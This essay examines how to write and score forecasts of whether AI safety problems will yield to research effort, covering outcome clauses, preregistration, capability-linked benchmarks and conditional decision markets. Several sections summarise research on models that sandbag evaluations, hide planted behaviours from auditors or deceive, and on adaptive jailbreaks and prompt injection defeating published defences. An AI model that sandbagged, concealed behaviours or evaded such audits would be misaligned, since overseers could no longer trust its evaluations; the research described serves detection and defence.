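# Forecasting whether AI safety problems will yield to effort, and scoring the forecasts

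## What a forecast of a safety problem's tractability is

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and to catch them when they don't. Some of the field's problems have been open for more than a decade, and researchers disagree about whether a few more years of work will solve them. A tractability forecast makes that disagreement testable by recording in advance the probability that a named problem will reach a stated outcome by a set date, given a stated level of effort. After that date, someone rules on whether the outcome occurred, which forecasters call the resolution, and the forecaster gets a score.

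Most public statements about safety problems do not have this form. A typical one is that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, will be solved in a few years. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) complained about a viral claim like this and about a policy memo claiming that the problem was already solved. The memo's claim can at least be checked, because it is about the present. A commenter on Casper's essay reported that two people connected with the memo had since admitted the claim was false.

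A forecast that a problem "will be solved in a few years" is too vague to score. Suppose that by 2029 researchers can put a readable label on most parts of a large model but still cannot use the labels to predict what the model will do next. An optimist could call the problem solved and a sceptic could call it unsolved, and both readings would fit the forecast because it doesn't define "solved". They could also disagree about the deadline, since "a few years" can mean anything from three to eight. If funding ends in the meantime, the optimist can add that the problem would have been solved had the work continued.

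### The parts of a forecast

Here is the same belief rebuilt, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Part | In the vague claim | In the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Interpretability" | Finding a hidden flaw in a language model by examining its internal activity |
| Outcome clause | "solved" | A team that sees only internal activity identifies the planted flaw in at least 8 of 10 test models, and beats a team using the best method that ignores the internals |
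| Effort clause | none | At least 300 researchers work full-time on interpretability in each year from 2027 to 2029 |
| Date | "in a few years" | 31 December 2029 |
| Probability | "will" | 40% |
| Judge | none | Three named researchers from outside both teams, who publish their ruling by March 2030 |

Two people can now disagree about the 40% but agree on what would count for or against it. If only 100 researchers turn up, the forecast is void and nobody scores it. The test is realistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic, the AI company he heads, in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

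The judge matters because a forecast's wording can leave its outcome open to dispute. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recounts a bet from 2016 about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear how to settle the bet because the wording didn't define "regularly sell" or "restaurant". The parties ended up with an arbiter, who had to make the question more precise after the bet had been made. Forecasts about AI safety use terms like "robust" and "deceptive", which are much harder to define than "restaurant".

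A forecast should state its probability as a number. The word "likely" cannot be scored until someone decides what probability it stood for, and by then they may be biased by knowing the outcome. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) note that scholars, practitioners and pundits in foreign policy often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015) lists a willingness to make fine distinctions of probability among the traits of the best performers in his forecasting tournaments.

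A fair objection is that the forecast in the table now covers only ten test models, not whether interpretability will be solved. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions people care about are too loose to enter in a tournament, and those that can be scored without dispute tend to be about small things. He proposes asking clusters of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. That seems the best anyone can do here too, so a single resolved forecast will rarely settle an argument about a whole field.

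### Claims that resemble it

The most similar forecasts are those of AI capabilities, which predict how well AI systems will do at some task, such as what share of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark the best model will solve by a given June. They can be scored the same way, but they usually lack a clause specifying the effort, which they don't need as long as companies keep funding capabilities work. A safety problem may attract ten researchers or a thousand, so if the forecast doesn't specify the effort, a "no" could mean that the problem was hard or that hardly anyone worked on it. Skill at one kind of forecast also doesn't guarantee skill at the other, since in 2022 progress on MATH far exceeded the forecasts while progress on a robustness benchmark fell short of them.

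Forecasts of how a particular model will behave belong with the capability forecasts, even when the behaviour matters for safety. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* (2026) made such predictions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and checked them against data from the model's real use. These predictions are valuable to a company deciding whether to release a model, but they don't show whether another year of research would improve the model's behaviour.

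Someone might be 70% confident that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, is very hard. That credence concerns only the problem itself, whereas a tractability forecast also concerns the world's response to it. A hard problem can be solved through enormous effort, and an easy one can remain unsolved because nobody funds the work. The credence should inform the forecast, but it can't be scored, because no date will ever settle whether alignment is very hard.

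Research targets look most like forecasts because they have dates. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to solve, within four years, the problem of steering and controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It was unusually explicit about the planned effort, promising the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. But it gave no test for "solve" and no probability, and it also invited researchers to apply for jobs, which is a reason to expect ambition rather than a sober estimate. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised computing power. If the announcement is read as a forecast conditional on that effort, it would be void and should not be scored, so it can't be cited as proof that the problem resisted a serious attempt.

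Amodei's 2025 essay contains both a target and something close to a forecast. The target is Anthropic's goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also "bet strongly" that, on the current trajectory, interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. The bet has a time horizon, a rough effort condition ("current trajectory") and a rough probability ("strongly"). The two outcomes are worded differently, so they can only be compared loosely, but Amodei evidently doesn't mean the goal as a forecast, because it is about two years off and his bet allows five to ten.

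Forecasts also differ from verdicts reached with hindsight. After a method disappoints, many people remember having doubted it. Some of them did, but without a dated record we can't tell which ones, or how strongly. The strength matters because someone who was 55% confident that the method would fail should get a different score from someone who was 95% confident.

### Preregistration

Other sciences guard against hindsight by preregistering, which means recording a prediction and the rule for judging it in a public, dated record before the result is known. *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science* (Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou, 2018) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave three rules for testing a hypothesis. He said that a researcher should state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations, should not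 pick the kind of prediction for which the hypothesis is already known to do well, and should note the failures as honestly as the successes.

Preregistration is compulsory in medicine, where US law requires researchers to register clinical trials and the leading journals rarely publish unregistered ones. Psychologists took it up in the 2010s, after other laboratories failed to reproduce a run of findings. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) explains that people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. Preregistration guards against this, because a vague prediction is easy to reinterpret to fit the result. In the paper's example, a researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, finds that one improved, and then decides that this was the one that mattered. The same thing happens in AI safety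 when a researcher predicts progress on interpretability and chooses which of five benchmarks counts after seeing the results.

Some evidence comes from 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 on were registered, and 2 showed such a benefit. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome late. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the later drugs may simply have been worse. Kaplan and Irvin checked two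 other explanations, tougher comparison treatments and industry sponsorship, and found that neither accounted for the drop. Nosek and colleagues, who cite the study, acknowledge that preregistration's benefits have not yet been proven experimentally.

Registration does not stop researchers from changing their plans, but it lets readers see what changed and when. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a study which found that researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome between protocol and publication in 62% of the clinical trials it examined. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved its method after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before the team first looked at the outcomes. The team then found an error in some of the registered estimates. Readers can trust the April revision more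 than a correction made after the team had seen the outcomes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also published a log of departures from its plan, including a change to its main statistical method and a second phase that reused test items instead of using new ones as planned.

Forecasters can still report selectively after registering their predictions. A forecaster can file twenty predictions privately and publish only the one that came true without breaking the rules of any single registration. Nosek and colleagues point out that one popular service, AsPredicted, lets users keep completed forms private forever, which makes this possible. Publishing every forecast in the set prevents it. But even a complete public set can consist of safe bets, which violates Peirce's second rule, or rely on a measure that has little to do with the problem. A writer can also dwell on the flattering results.

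Ledgerwood, in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguishes registering what one expects from registering how one will analyse the evidence. A tractability forecast needs both a registered probability, which commits the forecaster to a belief, and a registered measure, which prevents the judge from picking a convenient one later. Neither is routine in AI research, where, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), publication venues do not require preregistration.

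### Three safety problems

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep giving right answers when someone tampers with its input. In the classic case, an attacker changes a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now labels it a truck. Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within set limits. The limits are necessary because an attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give help its developers meant it to refuse, are a looser version of the problem. Amodei notes that jailbreaks can be discovered only by trial, so the absence of known attacks does little to show that a model is secure.

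Interpretability research tries to explain a modern AI model's inner workings, which nobody writes by hand. Training produces billions of numbers, and how they combine into an answer is not obvious from looking at them. Individual artificial neurons mostly respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate those concepts. It takes the list of numbers describing a model's activity at one point and turns it into a much longer list, almost all zeros, from which it must be able to rebuild the original. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list stands for one readable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million such entries, or features, in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A probe is a simpler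 tool. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, record the model's internal activity on each, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Unlike an SAE, a probe requires researchers to choose in advance what to look for.

Deception detection means trying to tell when a model's output is misleading in a way that its internal activity would reveal. For example, a model might report that it has finished a task while its internal activity contains the information that the task is unfinished. Questioning the model is a weak test because its answers may also be deceptive. Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Probes and SAEs are natural candidates because they examine the model's internal activity. To train or grade a detector, researchers need cases where they already know that the model is deceiving. These are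 hard to get, so researchers mostly produce them by training or instructing a model to lie under artificial conditions. A detector that catches these lies may miss lies that a model tells without being trained or instructed to.

### What a scored record could be used for

People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is hard should expect different things from the next few years of research, and a forecast can make that difference explicit. Tetlock suggests asking how likely an event would be if one view were correct, and how likely if the other were. The ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the event should multiply the odds between the views. If the "easy" view gives the outcome in the table a 70% chance and the "hard" view gives it 20%, the outcome would multiply the odds in favour of "easy" by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, taking someone who began undecided to about 78%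 for "easy". If the outcome did not happen, the odds would be multiplied by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, taking the same person to about 27%. Further forecasts would move the odds further, but by less than the product of their ratios if the same breakthrough would settle several of them.

Forecasts on which both camps give the same probability are useless for this purpose, however well they score, so someone has to find questions on which people disagree. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters and drew out 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk.

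A foundation choosing between funding robustness and deception detection wants to know what its next ten million dollars would change, and forecasters with a good record on past safety problems would be worth asking. Those forecasters could include language models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models predict the results of economics studies from their preregistered plans, using studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Vivalt concluded that such forecasts have considerable scope to inform policy and research. The test was possible because economists had filed the plans and then published the results.

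## Stating what would count as the problem having yielded

The outcome clause of a forecast specifies what observable result would count as the problem having yielded. It substitutes a measurement for the problem, so a forecast can resolve YES while the problem remains, or NO after it is gone. Most candidate measurements are of five kinds: a score on a fixed benchmark, a win over a baseline on a useful task, success in a blind audit with a planted flaw, robustness against attackers who adapt, and the ruling of an expert panel.

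### Five kinds of outcome clause

A score on a fixed benchmark, meaning a set of test items with a scoring rule, is the easiest criterion to judge, but it misses whatever the items or the rule leave out. In the benchmark R-Judge, for example, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated the F1 of a program that always answers "unsafe". If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, the program scores 2π/(1+π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so it scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models they tested scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. A clause requiring an F1 of 0.65 would therefore resolve YES for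 a program that has no such ability.

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. A detector that catches 99% of unsafe records and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.99 on R-Judge's mix. If the maintainers switched to a more realistic mix, with one unsafe record in a hundred, the same detector would score 0.66, and a clause requiring 0.80 would resolve NO. Test items can also leak into a model's training data, which *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) lists as one reason many public benchmarks are invalid. All of these problems can arise before anyone deliberately optimises for the score.

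Requiring a technique to beat the best simpler method (the baseline) on a useful task comes closer to testing what an engineer wants to know. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) this way in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they complain that most studies instead grade SAEs on proxies, such as how accurately they rebuild the model's activity.

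The weak point of a clause requiring a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to beat a baseline is the choice of baseline. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI agent various tools for finding them. In one model, the hidden behaviour was scepticism of AI regulation. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, in 8 of 16 when it also had an SAE, and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals. The SAE result would therefore resolve YES against ordinary chat and NO against either of those two tools. This example also favours SAEs, which gave little benefit on any type of model across the whole set. A clause requiring a win could also resolve NO on a solved problem. If ordinary questioning one day exposed every hidden flaw, an SAE that did the same would only tie.

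A blind audit, like the exercise with planted flaws that Amodei described, tests whether a method works when the investigators don't know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set an unusually complete win condition for an audit of sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. The auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every other model. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. After 160 person-hours, they had classified 1 of the 5 models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified 2 of the 5 correctly.

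That is clearly a NO. Yet training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This eased the practical problem without making sandbagging easier to detect, since a developer who only needs to know what a model can do might not care whether it had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that sandbagging they planted may be easier to train away than sandbagging that arises on its own.

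An audit that finds planted flaws may not find natural ones, so a question scored on planted flaws can resolve YES when the problem hasn't yielded. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training models on either documents describing them or example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditing agent had ten guesses at each behaviour. On the easiest combination of training methods, one tool led the agent to the right answer in 86.6% of runs, but on the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A clause that requires success on "8 of 10 test models" without specifying which models would probably resolve YES on the easy ones and almost certainly NO on the hard ones.

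For robustness, the usual criterion is that a defence survives attackers who study it and adapt to it. This tests how the defence holds up when somebody is trying to break it, which replaying old attacks does not. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A clause based on the original tests would have resolved YES for most of these defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also retested published defences, presents its results as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers. A judge should likewise resolve a forecast using the attack its clause specified, even if that attack now looks weak.

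A yes-or-no test of survival, though, doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a clause requiring complete survival would have resolved NO every time. But the institute also found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. If a developer aims to put attacks out of reach of everyone but a few specialists, a defence could achieve that and the clause would still resolve NO.

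A panel of experts can consider the whole problem, including whatever the narrower tests leave out, but it measures informed opinion and misses errors that the panellists share. For example, Stephen Casper criticised a policy memo for calling interpretability solved, and a panel of the people behind that memo would presumably have resolved the question YES. Panels can also be too strict. In the sandbagging audit, the referee's legibility rating worked like a small panel ruling, and a team that classified all five models correctly could still have lost if the referee rated its evidence 3 out of 7. Panels seem better suited to settling disputes about a measurable clause than to replacing it.

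### Casper's five tiers

In October 2024, Casper proposed five tiers of rigour for judging interpretability research. They also work as a scale for outcome clauses. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented example in which researchers use SAEs to remove a harmful behaviour from a model.

| Tier | What researchers have shown | A forecast question at that tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | They assert an interpretation of what they see | Will a team publish a feature that it says represents the behaviour? |
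| 2. Basic science | The interpretation leads to a prediction, usually a simple one, that comes true | Will the feature become active on new examples of the behaviour? |
| 3. Streetlight or toy demos | The tool does a useful type of task under easy or hand-picked conditions | Will a team remove a behaviour of its own choosing by editing the feature? |
| 4. Useful engineering | The tool does the task uniquely well, or competitively with other techniques | Will the edit work at least as well as ordinary retraining, on behaviours that outsiders choose? |
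| 5. Net safety benefit | The tool also reduces risk more than it helps to advance capabilities | Will using the tool lower the overall risk, allowing for any capabilities it adds? |

A streetlight demo is named after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Casper put Golden Gate Claude in this tier. Anthropic had made that model by turning up an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it keep mentioning the bridge. He thought researchers had only just reached useful engineering, with a study that extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. He also thought nobody had shown a net safety benefit.

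Moving up one tier can change the probability a great deal. Useful engineering, unlike a demo, requires a fair comparison with other techniques, and Casper wrote that he would have given his own predictions about SAEs much higher probabilities without this requirement. If one person puts 80% on "SAEs will be able to fix harmful behaviour" and another puts 15%, they may differ only in the tier they have in mind.

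Benchmark scores for how well an SAE's features match their labels belong to the basic science tier, and a win over a strong baseline belongs to useful engineering. A blind audit can belong to either, depending on how hard the flaws are to find and what the auditors have to beat. People care most about net safety benefit, but it is difficult to see how anyone would resolve a question in that tier without relying on a panel.

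### Benchmarks that rise with general capability

Scores on even a well-made benchmark may rise for reasons that have nothing to do with safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that differed most between models. This sum served as each model's capability score and accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.

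Next they ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

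| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Robustness to a fixed set of tricky texts | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench requests | −31.4% |
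| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The name of the property being measured was a poor guide to whether a benchmark was tied to capability, as the two robustness rows illustrate. The choice of formula also mattered. When calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, was measured with the Brier score, its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%, because that score also rewards being right more often. With a formula that isolates the calibration error, the correlation was 20.1%.

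*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the work on the forum LessWrong, where some readers raised objections. One, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and so may also have had more safety work done on them. If so, safety research could be producing some of the correlation. The author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and might not hold for later models. Another reader, nostalgebraist, noted that the potential for misleading claims depends on how much a score rises with capability. If all models score nearly the same on a benchmark, the correlation can be high and still leave little improvement for anyone to claim.

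Later work broadly supports the finding but complicates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. A typical item in BBQ, a test for social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say, and a model might miss it because of bias or poor reasoning. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

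Wang and colleagues found that whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on the metric. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. This second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Correlations from so few models deserve little trust, and Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 is not very large either.

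A forecast based on a capability-linked benchmark tests scaling more than it tests safety work. Suppose someone predicts that by 2029 the best model will score 95% on a new benchmark like TruthfulQA, and it does. Bigger training runs might have produced that score without any research on truthfulness. Optimists and pessimists about such research could both have expected the score, so reaching it wouldn't show which group was right.

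When scores fall as models become more capable, the error is the opposite one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that a model like GPT-5 can help with weapon design in ways that GPT-2 couldn't. Researchers could make good progress on suppressing such help and still see a worse score on each new model, so the forecast would resolve NO.

The obvious fix is to write a comparison into the clause. The judge can compare one base model with and without the safety technique, or require a score well above what the model's general capability would predict. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of norms like holding the model fixed, because follow-up studies have tended to drift away from them. That concern is weaker for a forecast, because the judge has to apply the clause as written. Some people only want to know whether the problem will go away, whatever solves it. For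 them, a capability-linked benchmark is fine if it measures the property they care about, and a confident YES forecast is a reason to spend safety money elsewhere.

### From "it resolved YES" to "it was tractable"

People will be tempted to treat a YES as proof that the problem was tractable. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The event in the outcome clause happened.
2. If that event happens, the problem is solved or nearly so.
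3. Work on the problem brought the event about.
4. That work took no more effort than the forecast assumed.

If all four premises hold, the problem was tractable at that level of effort. The argument is valid, but the YES supports only the first premise.

It can even be unclear whether the event happened. InjecAgent is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions planted in material they read. When Wang and colleagues ran it, the share of usable replies ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. For the model with the lowest share, the result depends heavily on whether the judge counts unusable replies as safe, counts them as failures or leaves them out. Narrow wins are also hard to judge, because a technique that beats its baseline by one point may have done so by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty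 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A false YES occurs when the event happens but doesn't amount to a solution. We can partly check for this by seeing whether success carries over to a differently built test of the same problem. In one encouraging case, Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a separate jailbreak test. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, though with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. But Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks labelled with the same concept often correlated weakly, and that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Success on one benchmark may therefore depend a good deal on its format.

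Scaling is the main rival explanation for the event, but it isn't always the right one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict. A comparison on the same base model would provide this kind of evidence for a forecast. Without one, a YES doesn't show whether researchers solved the problem or it went away as models scaled.

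The premise about effort can fail even when the other three hold. If the forecast assumed that 300 researchers would work on the problem and 3,000 did, solving it doesn't show that 300 would have been enough.

### What the clause has to fix

A complete outcome clause settles the following before anyone knows the result:

- Data: the exact version of the test items and the mix of cases. For planted flaws, this includes how the other team put them in and who chose them.
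- Allowed tools: whether the investigators may look at a model's internals, retrain it or give it other software, and how many guesses they get. A dispute about calculators arose over forecasts of the MATH benchmark.
- Strength of attack: whether attackers can inspect the whole model, see its output probabilities or only read its replies. They also need a stated budget of computing power and hours, and the clause should specify whether skilled people attack as well as programs.
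- Baseline: a named method, someone with a reason to make it work well, and a margin of victory larger than chance would produce.
- Source: whose measurement counts, and whether a developer may report on its own system.
- Date: a calendar day by which the result must be public. "The next paper" won't do, because it leaves the deadline to a laboratory's publishing plans.
- Tie-breaks: how to treat unusable replies, conflicting results and a benchmark that its maintainers change or withdraw, and who rules on anything the clause failed to foresee.

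## Making a forecast conditional on a level of effort

A funder wants to know how much its money would change the probability that a problem yields. Let p(E) be the probability that the problem would reach the stated outcome by date T if the world put effort E into it, and let E₀ be the effort it would get without the funder's money. The funder needs to know the effect of effort, which is p(E) − p(E₀).

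Suppose a forecaster gives a problem a 35% chance of yielding by the end of 2029 with 100 researcher-years of work, and a 25% chance with 20. (A researcher-year is one person working full-time for a year.) The extra 80 researcher-years raise the chance by 10 percentage points, or one point for every eight researcher-years. A problem with chances of 90% and 88% at the same two levels of effort would be more tractable in the everyday sense, but a funder would have much less reason to pay for the extra work.

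At most one of the two programmes will happen. If the field puts in 100 researcher-years, a judge can score only the 35% forecast. If it puts in 20, the judge can score only the 25% forecast, and if it puts in 60, the judge can score neither.

The outcome at one level of effort still gives some evidence about what would have happened at the other. If extra work never turns a success into a failure, then a failure with 100 researcher-years means that 20 would have failed too. A success with 100 leaves open whether 20 would have been enough. The forecaster's numbers imply a 25% chance that the problem yields at either level, a 10% chance that it yields only with the larger effort, and a 65% chance that it yields at neither. After a success, the chance that the extra 80 researcher-years were necessary is therefore 10/35, or about 29%, so a funder who credited the success to the extra money would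 probably be wrong.

Checking the 10-point difference itself would take about 660 comparable problems, more than AI safety has. Researchers would need about 330 at each level of effort for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 35% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level.

Forecasters can make their forecasts more likely to be scored by attaching each probability to a range of effort, such as 80 to 120 researcher-years, though a wide range combines quite different levels of effort. They can also forecast the effort itself and use that to calculate an unconditional forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects the larger programme with 30% probability and the smaller one with 70%, and gives them a 35% and 25% chance of success. The unconditional forecast is then 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 25% = 28%, which a judge can score whatever happens to the funding.

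### Void forecasts and promising problems

Much of the theory of conditional forecasts comes from work on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. Traders treat a price of $0.12 as a probability of about 12%. A conditional contract also refunds the buyer if its condition isn't met. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, conditional on Dynomight revealing their identity. A trader who pays $0.12 gets it back if Dynomight stays pseudonymous. Otherwise, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight comes out against aspartame by 2027 and nothing if not. A forecast made without money is voided, or left unscored, if its condition isn't met.

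The refund is fair to the forecaster, but it affects what the probability means. Dynomight objects that even a perfect conditional price gives the chance of the outcome if we *observe* the condition, which can differ from the chance if we *bring it about*. Another blogger, Anders_H, had raised the same problem in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015).

For research funding, the difference between forecasts conditional on high and low effort can be far from the actual effect of effort, because funders favor problems that already look promising. Suppose half of all problems are ripe, with a 50% chance of yielding, and half are stubborn, with a 10% chance, regardless of effort. Funders can partly tell which is which, so they give 100 researcher-years to 80% of the ripe problems and 20% of the stubborn ones, and 20 researcher-years to the rest. Well-funded problems then yield 0.8 × 50% +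 0.2 × 10% = 42% of the time, and the others 18% of the time. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart should therefore forecast 42% given 100 researcher-years and 18% given 20. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the 24-point difference between them comes entirely from which problems were funded.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. If funders give more money to problems because progress on them is poor, the best-funded problems may have the lowest success rate, which would make the work look ineffective even if it helped.

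### When forecasts steer the money

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which a decision-maker opens a conditional market for each option, picks the option with the best price and voids the other markets. He calls government by this method futarchy, and most of the argument about conditional forecasts has taken place in discussions of futarchy.

A coin game devised by Dynomight shows how badly the prices can mislead. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. A bet on B therefore counts only if B always lands heads, since otherwise its price collapses and the organiser flips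 A. Traders should pay nearly $1 for B from the start, even though A is more likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey ran the game as an experiment, and Dynomight reports that everyone did bid B far above A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices mislead in such cases, and says this happens because the decision-maker uses information that arrived after traders set the price. He proposes letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market, and announcing the decision just before it happens. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each time it could be made, with "wait" as one of the options.

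Making a forecast conditional on the total effort spent seems workable for a single grant that a committee will decide on soon, but it suits a long research programme poorly. Suppose forecasts recorded in January 2027 are each conditional on 100 researcher-years of work by the end of 2029. If funders drop the problems with poor early results in 2028, most of the forecasts that get scored will be about problems with good early results, and their success rate will overstate how much the later money helped. A forecast will also be void if a team solves the problem after 30 researcher-years and everyone moves on, because the total never reaches 100. A condition that requires 300 interpretability researchers in every year from 2027 to 2029 has the same defect. Making the forecast conditional on money irrevocably committed at the start avoids both problems, because nothing people learn later can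 change whether the condition holds. However, funders can still choose to commit that money to promising problems.

Forecasters may also have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets put developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. Markets of this kind pay people for making the price more accurate, so an honest expert can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. The honest forecast leads the manager to hire B, and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by raising A's price to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires A. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because B's market is void if B isn't hired. *Manipulation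 in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this "ex-post costless manipulation". Someone who knows a lot about deception detection could profit in the same way by pushing down the forecast for robustness.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring formula fixes this if the decision-maker always takes the top-rated option. Chen and colleagues extended the result, showing that honest forecasts can be the best policy if and only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. The proof covers forecasters who weigh one forecast at a time and care only about their expected score. Their method divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the decision-maker would choose the option. Suppose a foundation funds its favourite with 95% probability and the alternative with 5%. If it funds the alternative, the score for forecasts about that option is multiplied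 by 20. A 5% chance of a twentyfold score is worth the same on average as a certain ordinary score, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision.

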